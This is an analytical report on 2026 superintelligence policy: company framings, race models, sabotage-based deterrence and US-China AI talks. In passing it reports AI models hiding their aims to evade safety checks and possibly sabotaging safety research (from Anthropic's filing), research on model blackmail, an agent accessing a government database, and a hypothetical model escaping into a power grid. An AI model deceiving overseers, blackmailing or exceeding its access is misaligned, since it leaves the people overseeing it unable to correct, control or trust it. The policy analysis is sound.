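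This is a reasonable answer to the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, but it works less well for other dangers. A courtroom has a judge and rules, and both sides are trying to win the same case. If one person uses AI to design a virus, giving everyone else a similar AI does not stop the virus. A balance of power also requires each agent to obey its user. Millions of agents built on one Meta model could all have the same fault, and then they would not restrain one another.

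Meta's business plan would also upset the balance. The company will offer free versions and auction extra computing power, so a litigant with more money could presumably buy more of it for their AI lawyer. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports open-source AI but told Fortune (2026) that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

### Wang's warning about a "handover"

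Alexandr Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division meant to build the company's superintelligence. He promoted "personal super intelligence" in a February 2026 speech at a summit in India, reproduced in Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026). His tone was very different that November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic's Claude.

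"Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote on X on 22 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He said models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He found it equally hard to imagine control over a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, and argued that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

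Wang meant superintelligence in roughly Bostrom's sense. The warning applies whether or not the system is personal, because a machine a thousand times more capable than its owner would be hard to control no matter who owned it.

People on both the left and the right criticized the post. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called it "madness" (with an expletive) and wanted elected officials to stop the companies. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings people needed. Wang replied that he had meant the path was not inevitable. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to be used for serving customers rather than for AI that improves itself.

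The delay is evidence of restraint, because Meta lost time in a competitive market. It is also awkward for Zuckerberg. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he had argued in August that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. The two positions are consistent only if one accepts that Meta should decide for itself when to delay a release.

Meta's statement about computing power is weaker, because "most" could mean 51%. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, mainly because of AI infrastructure, so a 51% share would leave tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment for self-improving AI. Nobody could hold Meta to the promise unless it published how it divides its computing power.

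### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted its freedom to pursue AGI by itself until the companies revised the agreement in October 2025. On 6 November, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in an essay called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.

Suleyman wants very advanced AI that always serves people, and he rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity" with a high degree of autonomy. The AI he wants would deal with particular problems and tend to specialise in one field. His examples are a companion that helps people learn and work, medical AI that diagnoses better than doctors, and AI that helps produce cheap clean energy.

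This goes further than Meta's adjective, because it would limit the system itself. A system without broad abilities or long-term plans of its own lacks much of what Carlsmith's argument for danger requires. But such a system is hardly a superintelligence. A program that diagnoses disease better than every doctor, and can do nothing else, is superhuman but narrow, like Stockfish.

Microsoft may find it hard to keep to its limits. A companion that helps with anything needs broad knowledge, and customers will pay more for one that can carry out long tasks without supervision. Carlsmith expected this kind of pressure to lead developers from specialised tools to systems that plan. Suleyman did not give a measurable limit on breadth or autonomy, or name anyone outside Microsoft who could enforce one. He acknowledged that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed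 to keep getting smarter than they are. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. The promise is valuable, but to keep it the company would have to notice the danger in time and admit to it.

The table below assumes that each company builds what it describes, and assesses how this would affect the main routes to catastrophe.

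| Route to catastrophe | Meta's "personal" version | Microsoft's "humanist" version |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI escapes human control | No safer, because the adjective only settles who gives instructions | Safer, for as long as the limits on breadth and autonomy hold |
| People use AI to cause mass harm | Possibly worse, because many more people have it | Little change, since AI that understands disease may also help someone to cause it |
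| A small group uses AI to seize power | Safer, if users rather than Meta really control their agents | Little change, because a limited system still obeys whoever runs it |
| People gradually lose influence | Uncertain, since people keep their own agents but let them make more decisions | Somewhat safer, if people continue to make the important decisions |

### Anthropic's "powerful AI" and its legal warnings

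Anthropic's leaders mostly avoid the word "superintelligence". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, prefers "powerful AI", which he described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He wrote that millions of copies could run at once, each working many times faster than a person, and summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

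The milder term describes much the same kind of system. One copy might fall short of Bostrom's definition, since being smarter than a Nobel laureate doesn't necessarily mean being much smarter. Millions of fast copies working together come close to Genewein and colleagues' standard of outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

Anthropic's plans also point beyond human level, and in substance its aim hardly differs from OpenAI's. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the company closely and often critically, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this process,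 which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is its core business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Mowshowitz was reading the S-1, the document that a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. It had to list the risks to investors, and it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several more specific warnings:

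- Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or put faults into the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline".
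- An AI catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry is able to cover.

The third warning is the most useful to a policymaker because the accord has auditors check whether a company's controls work, but one of the companies with the most experience of such tests warns that measuring alignment could get harder.

In other ways, the legal filing is tamer than what Anthropic's leaders say in public. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. In the filing, Anthropic says that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could cause safety incidents, attract regulators or damage its reputation. Mowshowitz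 complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and heavily downplays it.

There is reason to discount both kinds of statement somewhat. A chief executive who warns of disaster may want new laws, or may want people to think the product is extraordinarily powerful. The website The State of AI notes that a company describes its risks in a prospectus under legal liability. Investors who lose money can sue if the company left out something important, so its lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely disasters. Anthropic's warning therefore shows that the company takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but not that the company thinks it likely.

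The length of a company's risk section proves little about how dangerous its products are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's stock market launch. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, runs to 50,400 words, and few people see its products as a threat to civilisation.

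The duty to disclose is also narrow. Anthropic owes it to people who might buy shares, and the law does not require the company to reduce the risks it lists. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the contents, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite these risks, and the price closed 17% above the offer price on the first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). An investor can accept a small chance of losing everything in return for a large expected profit, but people who own no shares would bear the same catastrophe without the profit.

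### Should careful developers get there first?

Companies that describe their own product as a possible threat to humanity usually justify building it by arguing that someone will build it anyway, so it should be someone careful.

Altman already held this view in May 2015. Three months after his post about the threat, he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, gives a similar reason for working on frontier models. Governments use the same argument to justify trying to develop AI before rival countries do.

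A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the argument needs. Suppose that a reckless developer who builds superintelligence first has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful one has a 20% chance. If only reckless developers compete, the risk is 40%. If a careful developer joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

But another competitor also leaves everyone less time for safety. If the extra hurry adds 15 percentage points to each developer's risk, the careful developer has made things worse by joining:

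0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 55% = 45%.

With these numbers, joining helps only if the harm from the added hurry is less than 10 points. The calculation also assumes that someone is certain to build superintelligence. If it would not be possible without the careful developer's money and talent, the case for joining is even weaker.

In 2023, OpenAI's founders defended the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. They argued that its benefits are enormous, that it gets cheaper to build every year, and that more and more groups are trying to build it. Stopping it would therefore take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Yet in the same document they proposed an authority that would inspect every project above a threshold, and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. An authority that could find and inspect every large project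 could also shut one down. OpenAI could plausibly answer that countries would accept inspections more readily than a ban because they could still enjoy the technology's benefits, but then the obstacle to stopping is more political than technical.

The argument also assumes that careful developers remain careful. OpenAI's handling of its Superalignment team is evidence against this, because the company dropped its most specific safety commitment while competing to release products. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The State of AI names the researcher as Coxon, who had joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors moved ahead.

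Anthropic's legal structure is meant to help with this. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. However, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz believes that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. The structure therefore protects better against pressure from impatient investors than against a mistake by the founders.

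Finally, a careful developer has to use its lead to make the system safe, and the lead may be too short. In his August essay, Zuckerberg treats technology leads as lasting only weeks, while OpenAI thought in 2023 that the main alignment problems would take four years to solve. A leader also may not want to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

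Careful companies have nevertheless done useful work that a company not at the frontier could not. Anthropic's research on blackmail and other misbehaviour required access to frontier models, and competitors can read the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sensibly points out that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. The record gives a fair reason to want careful companies at the frontier, but much less reason to want them to hurry.

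### The case against having such a goal

Some researchers object to the goal itself, however carefully anyone pursues it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field, and most of their reasons apply at least as well to superintelligence.

The paper warns that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus. At Meta, for example, the chief executive has described a superintelligence that plans baking sessions, while the chief AI officer has described one that might take control of society. The paper also criticises researchers for treating the choice of goal as a neutral technical matter when it involves values, and for using "generality" to put off deciding what a system should be able to do. Researchers can then end up pursuing goals with little scientific or social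 merit because of money and circumstance. The paper recommends specific and varied goals, and a bigger role for other disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

The companies' essays contain several replies. Altman argued in *Reflections* that superintelligent tools could greatly speed up scientific discovery and so make people much more prosperous. On this view, one general goal serves many specific ones. The success of general models supports this view. Claude, which Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis proof, also writes software and answers customers' emails, and separate research programmes for each task might have achieved less.

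Zuckerberg agrees that there is no single answer to how people should live, and would let each user decide what their superintelligence is for. People could then choose how to use the technology, but not whether to build it. Suleyman comes closest to accepting the criticism by emphasizing particular problems, although Microsoft kept the word "superintelligence".

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is the most specific goal OpenAI has set, and outsiders will be able to judge fairly well whether the company meets it. The Superalignment team had wanted an automated researcher in order to solve alignment, but this one could also speed up the development of more capable AI, which makes the goal a step towards recursive self-improvement.

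## Superintelligence as a prize in the race between the United States and China

AI companies argue that someone careful should build superintelligence before someone careless does. Politicians apply this argument to countries, treating their own as the careful one, and American politicians usually treat China as the careless one. Since the renaming order, American officials have also called what they are racing to build "Super Intelligence".

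The US government has committed in writing to leading the world in AI, but not to building superintelligence as researchers define it. China's main national AI policies don't set that goal either. Official language still matters because each government has to guess what the other intends, and a race to superintelligence could begin just because one side believes the other has already started.

### What the American texts commit the government to

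The best-known proposal for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that these would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to superintelligence, since a system that beat the best person at every task would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale. The commission was therefore proposing a race to near-superintelligence, though it called the goal AGI and its recommendation was only advisory.

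Trump's January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, binds federal agencies. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and told agencies to find and undo measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that conflicted with this policy. The order does not define "dominance", which could mean having the best models, selling the most chips or writing the technical standards that other countries adopt.

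*America's AI Action Plan*, which followed in July 2025, describes a race in which the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" sets global standards and gains economic and military benefits. The plan largely aims to win customers for American AI. Its recommendations mostly concern deregulation, data centres and exports, though they include research on how models work and how to control them. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025) lists three orders that Trump signed straight after presenting the plan. They barred federal agencies from buying "ideologically biased" models, sped up the construction of data centres and power systems, and promoted exports of complete American AI packages.

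The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to build a scientific platform combining supercomputers, government data and AI agents that test hypotheses, rather than adopting the commission's proposal. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

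| Text | Stated aim | Firmest commitment | Names superintelligence as a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission report, November 2024 | Race to AGI | None, because it is advice to Congress | No, but its definition comes close |
| Dominance order, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | Write an action plan and review Biden-era measures | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win a race for the largest AI ecosystem | None by itself, but three orders put parts of it into effect | No |
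| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Faster scientific discovery | Build a research platform, if Congress provides the money | No |

The Genesis Mission could still contribute to superintelligence by helping to produce more capable AI. Its platform will train large models and automate research, and its priority fields include semiconductors. But the government can speed up AI development without having decided how far it should go.

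Officials who write about the policy of global AI dominance should now call it dominance in Super Intelligence, so a foreign reader could think the United States has adopted the commission's goal and gone beyond it.

### Who names superintelligence as the goal

Most Americans who describe a race to superintelligence have been speaking for themselves. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the country was in "a race toward artificial superintelligence". Beall (2025) meant this largely as a warning. He described the contest as "humanity against time and our own creation" and thought that any nation building one under present conditions could cause an existential crisis.

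By June 2026 some of the rhetoric was cruder. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Two days earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Both men were talking about AI as a whole, and neither said in these remarks what a country would have to build to win.

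The closest thing to an official claim came in September 2026 at the UN Security Council, where the United States described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump had announced superintelligence as the new name for AI at the UN the day before, so the phrase almost certainly meant frontier AI.

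China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". AGI would be a goal like OpenAI's, whereas general-purpose AI already exists, so some of the evidence that China is racing to build AGI depends on how the term is translated.

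Chinese safety policy treats machines beyond human control as a danger. The 2024 version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the authorities released version 3.0, with an updated list of risks, on 14 September 2026. Chinese companies can be bolder than their government. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

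No other national government has clearly adopted superintelligence as an aim, though ministers sometimes predict something like it. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told a Security Council debate in September 2025 that the world was "about to be flooded with super-powerful AI", according to the United Nations' record. His response was "resilience", a plan for living with the technology.

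### Does talk of a race create one?

The national case for racing is mostly about power. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission, told Reuters in 2024 that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If China would use that power badly and would not slow down regardless of what the United States did, then by holding back the United States would give up the advantage and gain nothing in return.

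This argument is strongest for abilities that a country can use while keeping control of them, such as finding flaws in a rival's computer systems. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because it assumes that the winner will control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a country would gain nothing by building it first.

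In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric can make countries feel insecure and make shared risks harder to discuss, even when nobody is racing. A real race encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and a victory could concentrate power in very few hands. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and politicians describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

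Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after race language had become routine in Washington. He found little evidence that China's leaders were in an all-out race to AGI or superintelligence, and warned that American claims of such a race could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese officials hear often enough that the United States intends to gain a decisive lead, they have a good reason to start the programme that Americans fear.

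The two countries compete for chips, researchers and customers, and would do so whatever politicians called it. A secret Chinese programme might also leave little public evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is most convincing about superintelligence as a goal. Ordinary commercial rivalry allows several winners and can last for decades, but a country that believes the first superintelligence will decide the whole contest has a reason to take almost any risk.

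### A model of the race: "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how rivalry affects safety when teams compete to build the first transformative AI. The teams could be companies or countries.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which ruins every team equally.

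Enmity is the model's measure of hostility. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. A team with no enmity therefore values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with the maximum enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and each knows the other's. Both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The follower can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower cuts its safety and takes the lead.

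The leader can prevent this by choosing 0.4, which raises its score to 0.3. The follower would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. The general rule for two teams, up to a maximum of 1, is:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

The chance of disaster is therefore 60%, although both teams would much prefer a safe result. It rises to 80% with an enmity of 1 and falls to zero with an enmity of 0.2, because at that level the follower no longer minds losing enough to gamble.

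In practice nobody knows the lead in advance. If chance sets both capabilities somewhere between 0 and a maximum *m*, averaging over every possible lead gives this formula, where *e* is enmity and is no greater than *m*:

average chance of disaster = *e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²).

A larger *m* means that skill matters more compared with cutting safety.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster when *m* = 1 | Chance of disaster when *m* = 2 |
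|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster with *e* = 1 and *m* = 1 is 50%, compared with 67% when both know both capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly equal have a reason to abandon almost all caution, while teams that don't know respond only to how close a race is likely to be. Adding teams increases the danger in the version without information, where the chance of disaster rises to 75% with four teams.

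Most of these results depend on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly through society, a team loses much less by finishing second, so the team behind has less reason to gamble. The model also treats safety work only as a disadvantage in the race. Some alignment work makes products more useful, since customers want systems that follow instructions, and a team would do that work even in a close race.

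The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a team can eliminate all risk by choosing a safety level of 1, as if alignment were a solved problem that only took time to apply. With current methods, even a developer with no competitors could not do this.

The teams also cannot negotiate or inspect each other, though real governments can try to. If the teams could, both would gain by promising to keep a high safety level and letting the more capable team win, provided each could check that the other kept its word.

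The rule also shows how a policy meant to secure a lead could reduce safety. Suppose that restrictions on chip exports widen America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.40 to 0.375, because the increase in enmity outweighs the larger lead. These numbers are invented, but anyone who supports export controls as a safety measure has to estimate their effects on both the lead and enmity. Calling the other country a supervillain, by contrast, increases enmity without widening the lead.

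### Deterring a bid for sole control

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to stop a race. It opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would notice the project and respond before it succeeded. Wang, now a Meta executive, warned in November 2026 against a "handover" to AI.

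A country that builds superintelligence could gain overwhelming power over all the others, or it could lose control of the system and everyone may die. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They think it already describes the situation between the great powers and want governments to make it more stable.

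The scheme works by gradual escalation:

1. Each state spies on its rivals' most advanced AI projects.
2. If a project looks like a bid for sole control, rivals sabotage it secretly, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run.
3. If that fails, they attack its data centres or power supply openly with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, they bomb the data centres.

Ideally, no government would go beyond spying to sabotage, because a government that expected its project to be sabotaged wouldn't start it. Deterrence is only one of the strategy's three parts. The other two would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen the country's own industry, including its supply of chips.

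The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is modeled on nuclear deterrence, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison is flawed. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable strike, whereas sabotage has to come beforehand, when the project might still be harmless. Sabotage may also only delay the project, since a country can repair its computers and start again.

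Detection is a serious problem. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are serving customers or designing the next model. An advance in training methods might not require a new building. Hendrycks and co-authors answer that spies can learn a lot from a project's staff and communications, and that large projects still need huge numbers of chips. That is plausible for the biggest American companies, which have often struggled to keep secrets. But a state would need reliable information within months, or perhaps weeks if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

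Better spying would also give governments information about their rivals' progress, which raises risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can respond to that information only by hurrying, whereas MAIM gives governments a way to stop the leader. The information may therefore make the race safer if sabotage works, but may push both sides to go faster if sabotage usually fails.

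Hendrycks and co-authors focus on a trigger for sabotage that comes before superintelligence, namely recursive self-improvement that runs largely without people. This is easier to recognise than superintelligence, but companies approach it gradually as their models take on more of the research. Taken literally, the scheme would give Beijing a reason to sabotage OpenAI before March 2028, when the company aims to have an automated AI researcher.

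The official use of "Super Intelligence" makes mistakes about the threshold more likely. A Chinese intelligence analyst judging whether the United States is trying to gain sole control of superintelligence can read the president's promise that the country will lead the world in "Super Intelligence". The analyst probably knows that Trump has renamed all AI this way. But deterrence also has to work when a message is urgent, the translation is poor, and a minister who may not know about the renaming has time to read only one page.

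The most serious objection is that an attack on an American data centre, which may also serve hospitals and banks, could escalate into a war unrelated to superintelligence. Hendrycks and co-authors reply that states can begin with covert measures that kill nobody, and should tell each other in advance how they would respond. They recommend putting the relevant data centres far from cities and suggest inspections, which could show that a project isn't a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the scheme is better than the alternatives.

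Their case is stronger as a warning than as a plan. A government that announces a race for sole control of superintelligence should expect a nuclear-armed rival to interfere. But for that interference to be predictable, the two governments would need to agree on thresholds, inspections and a quick way to explain accidents. If they could agree on all this, they could probably agree to limit the dangerous projects directly.

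### The Security Council meeting in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

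Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Russian state outlet RT, in *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), reports that he also supported diplomacy and said the United States was taking steps to develop AI safely. But he did not accept rapid progress as a reason to pause development or create new structures to restrict it.

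Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" a year earlier, and in February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he traced this approach to Vice President Vance, who had tried to move the international discussion from safety to opportunity.

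Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that protecting national sovereignty does not protect a country from a pandemic someone abroad creates with AI. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent built in California had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia's sovereignty had not kept the agent out, and the country has little say over how American companies test their models.

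China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite position. He warned against "digital hegemony", called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight. His position sounds more cautious and also suits China's interests, because a country that is behind in advanced AI gains from rules that restrain the leader or make it share. Whether China let foreign inspectors into its own data centres would be a better test of its position.

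The experts and executives who briefed the Council wanted more cooperation than Washington did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building ways for states to verify one another's promises.

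The UN Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The Council cannot adopt a global rule while the American position stays the same, which leaves the two governments to deal with each other directly.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing included talks on AI guardrails, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, saying the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

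The second summit took place in Washington the day after the Security Council meeting. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this made even Xi sound more concerned than Trump.

The summit nevertheless produced the most practical result of the year. Both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to continue a dialogue on AI. Neither step limits what anyone may build, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

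An incident channel could still be very useful. Suppose an American model escapes during testing and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack. The American government could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and help them shut the model out. But it would have to know about the incident first, and in 2026 companies sometimes took weeks or months to notice or report one. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a country planning a real attack could give the same one.

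The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said both leaders were very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but had not gone into a specific definition. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips.

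Bessent made the firmest claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent considered this separate from the competition over AI.

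The two governments' accounts of the autumn overlap less than the headlines suggest.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, both governments announced it |
| Name of the technology, September | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China's account of the November talks still refers to AI | Yes, in the White House's account |
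| General approach, November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary, but regulation could hamper innovation | AI should be "always under human control" | General statements only |
| Military decisions, November | Humans must always take part | No matching written statement | No |

The last row relies on Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), which found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump gave no details of the joint guardrails.

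Bessent was a senior official who had just returned from the talks, so there is no good reason to think that he invented the understanding. But an oral understanding is easy to deny or reinterpret. A firmer version might look like the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that statement, which covered one decision and used words that both armed forces understood.

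The 2026 understanding is broader and much vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who examines the evidence and decides, or one who has two seconds to press a button. "Major" might exclude a single drone strike. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

"SI" may also be misunderstood in Chinese translation. Chinese has no capital letters, and the natural translation of "Super Intelligence" is *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the Chinese title of Bostrom's book. A Chinese officer who read Bessent's words in translation could think the restriction applied only to a machine that does not exist yet. Under the American definition, it applies to any military decision made by AI, including decisions made by software that both armed forces already use.

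## Proposals to pace or cap development

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have not agreed to slow AI development. In 2026, the best-known calls for a slower pace came from people who build AI. They want pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging development without stopping it. Most of them still want very capable AI, as long as safety work keeps up with it.

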